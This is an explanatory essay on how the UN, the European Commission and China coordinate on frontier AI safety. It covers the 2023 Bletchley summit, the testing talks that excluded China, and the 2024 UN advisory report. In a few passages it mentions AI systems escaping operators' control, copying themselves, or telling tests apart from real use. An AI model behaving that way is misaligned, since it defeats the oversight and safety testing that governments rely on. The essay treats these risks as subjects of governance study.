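# The United Nations, the European Commission and China in international coordination on frontier AI safety

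## What the UN, the European Commission and China can each do about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities and risks nobody yet fully knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies "general-purpose" to models that, unlike systems built for a single job, can write text and software, produce images and carry out actions on a computer. According to the same report, developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Which models count as frontier changes as developers release better ones. Some definitions also include danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses one that covers only models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The first, broader definition is safer for describing negotiations between governments,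 because they disagree about how large that risk is.

Those negotiations began in earnest in 2023. Three actors have been involved throughout: the United Nations (UN); the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU); and China, the main developer of advanced AI outside the United States.

The UN, the European Commission and China negotiate over frontier AI because its risks cross borders. Suppose a company in the United States trains a model, a cloud provider runs it in a data centre in Ireland, and a gang in Brazil uses it to break into hospital computers. American officials can reach the developer, Irish officials the data centre, and Brazilian police the victims, but no government can see or correct the whole chain. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), the gang can run its own copy without the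 data centre. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release.

Only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development needs, according to research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes most member states as dependent on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

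### The United Nations

The United Nations Charter divides power among several organs, and three of them matter here.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but its resolutions carry political weight and do not generally bind members. It also controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies. In August 2025 it set up the Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a recurring meeting on AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas. Member states do not have to wait for either body. Any state can table a resolution at any time, as Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United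 Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. The United States brought the first resolution on AI, and China followed with another.

The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1996 it adopted a treaty banning nuclear test explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

The fifteen-member Security Council is the UN organ whose decisions all member states must carry out. In 2004 it used this power to make general law, requiring every state to pass legislation against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could legally do something similar for frontier AI if it found a threat to international peace. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, so Washington and Beijing would both have to let the resolution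 pass. The Council's remit is also limited to peace and security. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a commentary on the Council's AI briefing of September 2026, complains that this mandate kept social and economic harms out of the discussion, and that many members did not want the Council to intrude on other UN agencies.

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff. He can convene meetings, appoint advisers, publish proposals and bring a threat to the Council's attention, but he cannot legislate, so his influence depends on states taking up what he suggests. For example, the Assembly created the Scientific Panel at the urging of Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*.

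### The European Commission and the member states

The Commission can enforce a law against AI companies directly, which no UN organ can do. The law is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and a Commission department called the AI Office oversees the duties it places on providers of general-purpose models. A provider in California falls under these rules once it offers its model on the European market.

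The Commission proposes EU laws such as the AI Act, but it cannot adopt or change them without the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states sit. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the AI Act excludes military uses. National ministries and intelligence services, which the Commission does not control, are therefore partly responsible for dealing with many of the dangers people fear from frontier AI, such as its use in cyberattacks by foreign states.

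Who represents the EU abroad depends on the subject. The Commission does so on matters such as trade and the AI Act. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, does so on foreign and security policy, as does the President of the European Council at leaders' level. The positions they present normally need the agreement of all 27 member governments. The Commission negotiates most treaties, but the Council of the EU must first authorise it to do so and later decides whether the EU joins. The EU is an observer at the UN, so it can speak but not vote. Its member states have their own votes, and France has a veto in the Security Council. EU governments that sign a call for controls on frontier AI therefore do not sign on the Commission's behalf, and a Commission promise at a summit does not commit their defence ministries.

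A further weakness is industrial. Mathias Risse, of Harvard University, argues that a commitment to rights without technological power yields "principled regulation of systems the regulator does not build and cannot fully steer". This fairly describes the Commission's position towards American and Chinese models, although a regulator can still block imports.

### China's ministries and regulators

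In China the Communist Party's leadership sets the line and state bodies carry it out. Foreign governments deal mainly with three of them.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates with other states, instructs the Chinese mission to the UN and presents Chinese proposals abroad, including the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. It does not regulate developers, which is largely the job of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Administration also controls online content and data and serves as the office of a Party commission. Companies must register many algorithms with it and pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. These rules focus on what reaches Chinese users and largely do not cover models that a laboratory trains but does not release. This is a gap if the concern is what a model can do before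 its release.

The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes, funding and ethics review. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has also acted as the office of a Party commission on science and technology. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handle planning and industrial policy.

Foreign governments can seek China's signature on an agreement through its diplomats, but to compare safety tests they also need its regulators or science ministry. The officials China sends to a meeting therefore give some indication of what the meeting can achieve. Even so, China's government has both leading developers under its jurisdiction and a veto in the Security Council, a combination the Commission lacks.

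### Why the United States cannot be left out

The same holds for the United States, on a larger scale. The United Nations' preliminary report counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The 500 largest known AI clusters had 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share at about 5 per cent. An agreement without the United States would not cover most of the companies it was meant for.

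American decisions already determine which models others may use. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, recounts how an export-control order took the American developer Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the US Department of Commerce restored access for about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and European officials could only complain.

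The US government does not want a global regulator either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reported. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies to invest in the organisation, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

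### Five degrees of coordination

Proposals for international action on frontier AI range from a shared report to a treaty with inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts the possible functions into two broad groups, one for research and the spread of technology and the other for rulemaking and enforcement. A finer scale, from weakest to strongest, helps in comparing what governments have offered one another.

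| Degree | What states do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Have experts assess the evidence together | Very little; no government has to act on the findings |
| Common tests and standards | Agree how to measure a dangerous ability and what a developer should do about it | Some freedom to write their own rules |
| Incident reporting | Tell one another when a model causes serious harm or escapes its operators' control | Some secrecy about security failures and industry |
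| Verification | Let others check that they keep an agreement, for instance by inspecting chips, records or data centres | Access to sites they regard as strategic |
| Binding limits | Accept in law that developers may not build or release certain models, or may do so only on conditions | Freedom to develop the technology as they choose |

The less ambitious forms of coordination are partly in place, mostly outside the UN. British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should go without that assurance. Common standards are less developed. Nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but the companies have no shared benchmark for these thresholds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development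 (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each keep a database of AI incidents. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable in detecting incidents and sharing information about them, since it would spare each country from building its own monitoring system.

An agreement can limit conduct and still be weak because it is not binding or cannot be verified. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not take decisions about nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. A binding ban can also lack verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The value of a binding limit on AI therefore depends on verification, which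 requires the consent of the states that host the developers. The General Assembly can organise shared science or a reporting scheme over the objections of a great power, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Guizhou without the host state's consent.

### Climate science, nuclear inspection and aviation as models

Designs for an AI institution usually borrow from older institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, discusses both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the other common model. Few specialists would copy any of these bodies whole, and many of those Hatz reviews prefer to combine functions from several. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* adds that arms control, human rights and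 trade each need separate arrangements.

The IPCC belongs on the lowest rung. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988. It does no research; volunteer scientists assess the published literature in cycles of roughly five to seven years, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The procedure is slow, but it produces a text that governments find hard to disown. Frontier AI poses two problems for this design. The first is the pace of progress. The UN preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that held, the length would double at least ten times within a six-year cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) accordingly recommended that the panel's working groups report every six months. The second problem, which faster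 publication would not solve, is access to evidence. Climate scientists work largely from open measurements, whereas government experts on AI see mainly the test data that developers choose to share, according to the same UN report.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations by counting and weighing material, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declarations did not match their samples, and the board reported the country the following year. The agency had detected the problem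 but had no power to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Accascina finds the precedent attractive because the agency works inside the facilities, which gives people in countries without a nuclear industry an assurance that those countries could not provide alone. But Hatz collects substantial objections. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the work, the technology changes faster than institutions do, and no event has produced agreement about the danger as Hiroshima did. Baker, one of the reviewed authors, replies that verification may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips, because they are physical objects. The supply chain supports his case, since the preliminary report lists single companies with 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps of chip production. But chips emit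 no radiation that would reveal a hidden stock, and chip controls come too late for a trained model whose weights have leaked.

The exemptions for nuclear powers may be a more serious obstacle than the physics. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also hold vetoes in the Security Council, accept IAEA inspection only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency with similar exemptions would have full access to countries with few or no frontier developers but limited access to the United States and China, where nearly all of them are based.

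ICAO is in the middle of the scale. Under a 1944 convention, its member states adopt standards for aircraft, crews, airports and accident investigation, and a state that cannot meet a standard has to notify the others of the difference. National authorities license airlines and certify aircraft, and ICAO audits those authorities. The standards have force because states are obliged to recognise one another's certificates only if these meet the agreed minimum, so a country with lax oversight risks having its airlines shut out of foreign airports.

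This division of labour is appealing for AI because national bodies would carry out the inspections and the international body would only have to check that they do so properly. But it depends on regulators knowing how to measure safety. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Aviation's sanction of refusing airliners permission to land would also work badly for AI, because a model can reach its users over a network or as a downloaded file. The closest substitute is to bar a model from a market, which the Commission can do in the EU and the Cyberspace Administration of China can do in China.

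## The first proposals and the dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park, 2023

### A first debate in the Security Council

Speakers mentioned all three of these older institutions at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Britain held the Council's rotating presidency and had chosen the subject, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. The Council took no decision, but the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), contains the opening positions of the Secretary-General, China, the United States and Britain, before any of them had an agreed text to defend.

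Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as its inspiration. He did not choose between them, although their powers are very different. The body he described would "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is far more than the IPCC does. He said this would be hard because the public already had powerful models, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree rarely seen in strategic technologies. As a first step he promised only an advisory board, which would report on the options by the end of the year. He set a deadline for one treaty, a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, but it was not about frontier AI.

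China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He used stronger language on safety than the American or British speaker, saying that humans should be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious consequences. He also wanted each country to build a governance system suited to its own conditions, so each government would presumably decide for itself when to pause. He was most critical of "certain developed countries", which he accused of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others. He did not name them, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China nine months earlier.

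The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, did not take up the idea of a new UN body. He described voluntary guidelines at home and a White House meeting with AI companies, and he invited other states to endorse an American declaration on military AI. He added, "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people," a principle that conflicts with China's internet censorship.

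James Cleverly did not mention the new body either. He listed eight existing institutions and processes, from UNESCO to the Group of Seven (G7), as partners for British policy. He also set out four principles, beginning with the principle that AI should support freedom and democracy. He announced that Britain would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. He said it would have to involve "the widest coalition of international actors", but did not say who would be invited.

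Two other speakers made arguments that came up again later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council that nobody had standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse, so companies knew more than the governments that were supposed to oversee them. Brazil's ambassador argued that AI was mainly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was a better place for a long discussion than the Council.

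### The Commission's idea of a global panel

Eight weeks later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), told the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address* that the world needed a body similar to the IPCC to advise policymakers on the risks and benefits of AI. She quoted the warning by hundreds of AI developers and academics that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on the body. Its work would support a fast, coordinated response and, with other efforts, lead towards minimum global standards for safe and ethical use.

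The comparison with the IPCC is loose because von der Leyen did not mention governments approving the panel's findings. Including the companies would make test data easier to obtain but would also let them help judge their own products.

Von der Leyen wanted Europe to lead the panel "together with partners" and did not place it under the UN. The panel was to build on the Hiroshima Process, the talks on advanced AI that Japan had started that year in the G7. The EU takes part in the G7, but China does not. Guterres and von der Leyen had both cited the IPCC within two months of each other, but they started from different groups of countries. Von der Leyen also called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world, although the Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating it.

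### The case against the invitation

Britain was deciding whether to include China in its "widest coalition" when the press revealed, in September 2023, that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025, but at the time Sunak confronted the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, over interference that Sunak called "unacceptable". LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reports that the government still invited China.

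The objectors were mostly members of Sunak's own Conservative Party, and the best known was Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister. In a letter she made public a week before the summit, she asked him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* and The Independent printed parts of it.

Beijing, she wrote, saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and had used technology to oppress millions of people. She also argued that, given China's attitude to international law, nobody could expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She cited a British precedent in a passage that *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes at length. In 2020 Oliver Dowden, by now deputy prime minister, had ordered the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. She thought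 the same concerns should have decided the guest list. She proposed working with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A delegate at a conference on general risks gains access to very little, unlike Huawei, which would have had equipment inside British networks. The Huawei precedent is a stronger argument against showing Chinese officials how British intelligence specialists test a model for dangerous abilities. The strength of the bad-faith argument depends on what a government signs. A broken promise to limit training could be dangerous if others had kept theirs, but the other parties lose little if China breaks a promise to hold more discussions.

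Cleverly replied that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology from the summit. When a member of parliament asked for an assessment of the invitation's possible effect on national security, the technology minister Paul Scully answered with the government's standard policy on China: protect institutions, align with partners, and engage where it is in the national interest (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). He added that the summit would address misuse that could lead to biological attacks or cyberattacks.

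Sunak still could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come after Beijing had accepted the invitation (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*). He later said inviting China "wasn't an easy decision" (NDTV, *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks*).

The United States, Japan and the EU could already hold talks without China through the G7. Japan was leading the Hiroshima Process and had told the Security Council in July that AI should be consistent with "our democratic values". Von der Leyen wanted her panel to build on that process, and the United States was a member of it. All three later signed a general text with China, then discussed testing without China. This suggests that they wanted to discuss risks with China but not to cooperate with it on security. It does not show that any of them asked Britain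 to exclude China.

### 1 November: the Bletchley Declaration

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, so the research ministry, rather than the regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), led its delegation. The British list of participants also included two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent.

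At the opening session, Wu offered closer communication on AI safety and called for an open and fair international framework, according to the Chinese state media report *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department administers the chip controls, appeared on the same stage and spoke of "global solutions to global problems" (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023).

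That day 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the signatories, but only three African states and not Russia. The signatories describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with certain narrow systems that could cause similar harm. They warn of deliberate misuse and of losing control over systems that do not follow human intentions. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledge the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

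The promises that follow are much milder. Governments will identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each will develop its own national policies, which may include developing ways to test models and giving public bodies the ability to do so. They will support an international research network on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024. Developers of unusually powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only encourage them to be open about their plans.

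The declaration contains no capability threshold, no duty to report incidents and no means of verification. It creates no institution and does not require any developer to delay or stop anything. It does not address military uses or whether companies should publish model weights. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear a total of five times, and governments twice reserve the right to follow their national circumstances and legal frameworks. Of the five degrees of coordination set out earlier, the declaration reaches the first, shared science, and alludes to the second, common tests.

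According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed stronger measures. Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, perhaps once the model crossed a capability threshold. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to turn voluntary commitments into law. The summary does not identify who made each suggestion. Britain carried these ideas over to later summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

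### 2 November: two meetings

On the second day the summit split into separate meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries. They agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Governments would nominate experts to advise him. This was the closest the summit came to the panel von der Leyen had proposed, except that Britain supplied the secretariat.

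Sunak chaired the other meeting, for what his government called like-minded countries. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and von der Leyen took part. The Daily Herald also lists the UN among the participants in a roundtable that he held that day. The meeting produced the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that names ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the EU and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral. It does not list the UN or China.

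The participants recognised that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should cover risks to national security, safety and society, and take place before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards common methods, and share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. A country without a frontier developer would therefore depend on what others chose to share. Britain contributed an AI safety institute, a public body that would test advanced models and study their risks.

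Donelan presented this to the House of Commons as a "game changer" and an agreement on government-led testing before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Her description goes further than the text, in which governments mostly "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances". No government gained the right to stop a release. Matt Rodda, speaking for the opposition Labour Party, asked what would happen if a company no longer wanted to cooperate. Donelan replied that legislation would take about a year, while the next models would come out within six months. Her reply gave a reason to begin with a voluntary scheme but did not answer his question.

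### Britain excluded China from the testing talks

News reports left the impression that China might have refused the testing statement. Quartz and the Daily Herald wrote that China was absent on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) corrected the claim of absence on 3 November, when the Chinese science ministry confirmed that Wu had been there. But Reuters also reported that the ministry had declined to say why China "did not agree" to the testing proposal, which implies that China had been asked to agree.

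The best evidence on whether China disagreed over testing comes from Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. On 8 November, Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him about the disagreement during the committee's inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford said that there had been none, and that the organisers had always intended one session on the second day for like-minded countries only. They had judged early on that a conversation about "quite intrusive safety testing" would never be appropriate with China. Wu had instead attended the ministers' meeting and supported the scientific report.

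Clifford had an interest in presenting the summit as harmonious, but other British statements agree with his account. Dowden had told Bloomberg on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions with like-minded countries. On the second day a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to the talks on testing. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported that Sunak did not dispute the premise and said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. The testing statement does not mention China, but in it the participants speak of working with governments that have "aligned interests". Britain, then, excluded China from the session, and there is no sign that it offered China the statement to accept or refuse, so how Beijing would have responded is unknown.

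Clifford gave two reasons for the exclusion. The first was that the participating countries had long cooperated on security, and China was not part of that cooperation. This is a serious reason, because testers who check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon have to know which information is dangerous. The second was jurisdiction. He said Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China and Western AI companies had none inside it, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". The separation was already incomplete, because Alibaba had published the weights of a language model in August 2023, and anyone abroad could download it. When a model is released this way, testing in the developer's home country matters to every other country.

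The division also limited what the invitation had achieved. Sunak and Donelan both pointed out that China had attended and signed, although sceptics had expected it to stay away or refuse to sign. This did not answer Truss, who had predicted that China would not keep its word. Her prediction remained untested because the text China signed contains so few commitments that a government could break.

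### What Guterres and von der Leyen asked for at the summit

Guterres told the summit that "the gap between AI and its governance is wide and growing", as Quartz reported. He wanted a global strategy based on the UN Charter and human rights law and carried out through multilateral institutions. He had appointed his advisory body a week earlier, and participants welcomed its potential role, according to the chair's summary. The UN therefore had work to do, but it had no authority over the summits or the tests.

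Von der Leyen asked for independent scientists with the resources to evaluate models, testing procedures accepted worldwide, a rule requiring developers to report and follow up every significant incident, and an international alert system. She wanted a future European AI office to work on these with the new institutes in Britain and the United States.

Guterres cared most about which countries take part. A UN process would give a say to the roughly 165 member states that had not been at Bletchley, most of which would use AI but not build it. Von der Leyen focused on what regulators need to be able to do, and a few capable governments could start on her list without waiting for the rest. The two requests are compatible in principle, but a government with few staff and little time has to choose which to pursue first. The summit mentioned Guterres's request and made a start on the science and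 testing von der Leyen had asked for, but neither of its main texts took up her proposed rule on incidents.

### Did China's presence weaken the text?

While discussing the differences between China and the West, Clifford told the committee that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". This lends some support to the view that getting China to sign required a weaker text. By comparison, on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the G7 leaders published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which they had written without China.

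| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to act | Mainly governments | Companies and other developers |
| Dangers named | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological risks, disinformation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves |
| Testing | One of several means by which developers should ensure safety | Internal and independent external tests before and after release |
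| Incidents | Nothing | Developers share information about them |
| Model weights | Nothing | Developers protect them against theft |
| Political values | Human rights | Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law |
| Legal force | None | None |

The code is clearly more specific than the declaration. Its eleven actions also include public reports on what a model can and cannot do, and labels that help users recognise AI-generated content. But much of the difference arises because a code for engineers and managers has to tell them what to do, while a declaration between states mainly sets an agenda. The governments at Bletchley did not treat the two as competing documents, and the chair's summary records an expectation that the code would serve as a baseline for leading developers.

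The testing statement is a fairer comparison because it came from the same host in the same week and also concerns what governments will do. Without China, the remaining governments agreed on who should test models and when, and they brought in the companies. But they accepted no legal obligation, and they too promised only to "plan", subject to their circumstances and their own laws. China cannot be the reason for that caution. Britain had chosen not to legislate yet. In the United States, an executive order of 30 October required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but the testing statement did not extend that duty to other countries.

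China's influence is easier to see in the political language. In July Cleverly had put freedom and democracy first among Britain's principles for AI, and under the G7 code developers should not undermine democratic values. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the word "democracy". China is an obvious reason, though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and any of the three might have objected. The declaration still mentions human rights, and its warning of catastrophic harm is no weaker than anything in the code.

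When the committee asked which points had been hardest to agree, Clifford cited open-source models and how broadly to define safety. He did not name China. Some participants valued open-source models for their transparency, while others feared them because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Both questions divided Western governments and companies among themselves, and would have been just as hard to settle if Wu had not attended.

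## The UN advisory report and the Global Digital Compact, 2024

### The High-level Advisory Body

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, and gave it a year to propose how the world should govern AI. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* web page, the body had 39 members from 33 countries. Guterres chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, submitted by governments or through a public call, and had to balance gender, age, region and expertise. Members served in a personal capacity, so they took no instructions from governments, but no government had promised to accept their proposals.

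The two members who worked in China were Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. Nobody from Alibaba or its Chinese competitors was a member. Members from American companies included James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the body, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Another member, Alondra Nelson, had been a science adviser in the White House.

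The members from the EU leaned more towards public policy. Carme Artigas, the other chair, was a Spanish secretary of state when she led the member governments' side in the final negotiations on the AI Act. Marietje Schaake was a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, and Anna Christmann was a member of the German parliament. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, funds work on the risk of human extinction from AI. No Commission official was a member.

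### Seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The members called it a "majority consensus" that none of them had to endorse on every point. This table compares the report's seven recommendations with the five degrees of coordination set out earlier.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Degree of coordination |
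|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year, and report on new risks as they appear | Shared science |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare rules and discuss serious incidents | Incident reporting, if states volunteer |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and point out gaps | Common tests and standards, without the power to set them |
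| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data | None; this is development aid |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for shared computing power, data and testing tools in countries that lack them | None directly, though it could spread common tests |
| Global data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for the data used to train AI | Common standards, but for data and not for dangerous abilities |
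| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Staff the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General | None of its own |

The panel would have 30 to 50 volunteer experts and an initial life of three to five years. It would build on other assessments, including the one Bengio was leading for the Bletchley governments, rather than do its own research. The members wanted it to publish every quarter, which would have addressed a common complaint about the IPCC. But the quarterly digests were to cover uses of AI for the UN's development goals. The panel would cover risks in its annual report, or in an extra one if something urgent came up.

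One of the two yearly dialogue meetings would focus on opportunities and the other on risks. States could use the dialogue to share incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of their agencies to respond. A dangerous failure that a laboratory's own staff contained would not fit that description. The members added in a footnote that the dialogue might also debate a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

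The main international standards bodies had adopted 58 AI standards by 2022 and 117 by the middle of 2024, but they had no agreed definition of "safety". The standards exchange was meant to address this problem. The members did not want the UN to write more standards. They noted, however, that an agency could one day check compliance against formal safety standards, and they suggested risk thresholds as an early subject for the dialogue. These two remarks are the closest the seven recommendations come to verification, and none of the recommendations calls for binding limits.

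The members estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. That was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. They acknowledged that the fund could not enable poor countries to develop frontier models, because even rich countries struggled to obtain enough computing power. It would pay for small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language.

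### How 118 countries came to belong to nothing

The best-known number in the report is 118, the count of countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI chose initiatives from outside the UN that included countries from several regions:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the Group of 20 (G20), both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty
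- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of mostly wealthy democracies
- a G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima Process
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial statement from the next AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024

It then checked which governments had endorsed each document or, for the treaty, joined the drafting. It did not count a country just for belonging to the EU or the African Union.

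The seven members of the G7 were the only countries that belonged to all seven initiatives. The 118 countries that belonged to none included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also included one of the 23 countries in the UN's Eastern European group, but none from the group that includes Western Europe and the United States.

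Leaving out the G7 statement, which only G7 members could sign, would not change the count of 118, because the G7 countries all belong to the other initiatives too. A more serious limitation is that the count measures signatures rather than influence. It treats a country that was refused an invitation the same as one whose government had no interest. China, which had signed at Bletchley and belongs to the G20, was a party to only two of the seven initiatives, so the gap was not confined to countries without an AI industry.

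### Why the members did not propose an agency

Guterres's terms of reference allowed the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted an agency with "muscle and teeth". The body declined to recommend one, for three main reasons. First, its consultations had not yet produced a convincing case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Second, such an agency would need treaty obligations to enforce, and no treaty existed. Third, the members wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

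The UN advisory body named three possible conditions for reconsidering whether to create an agency: the prospect that somebody would develop systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the AI of 2024. An agency might then set safety standards, watch for systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate the response to an emergency.

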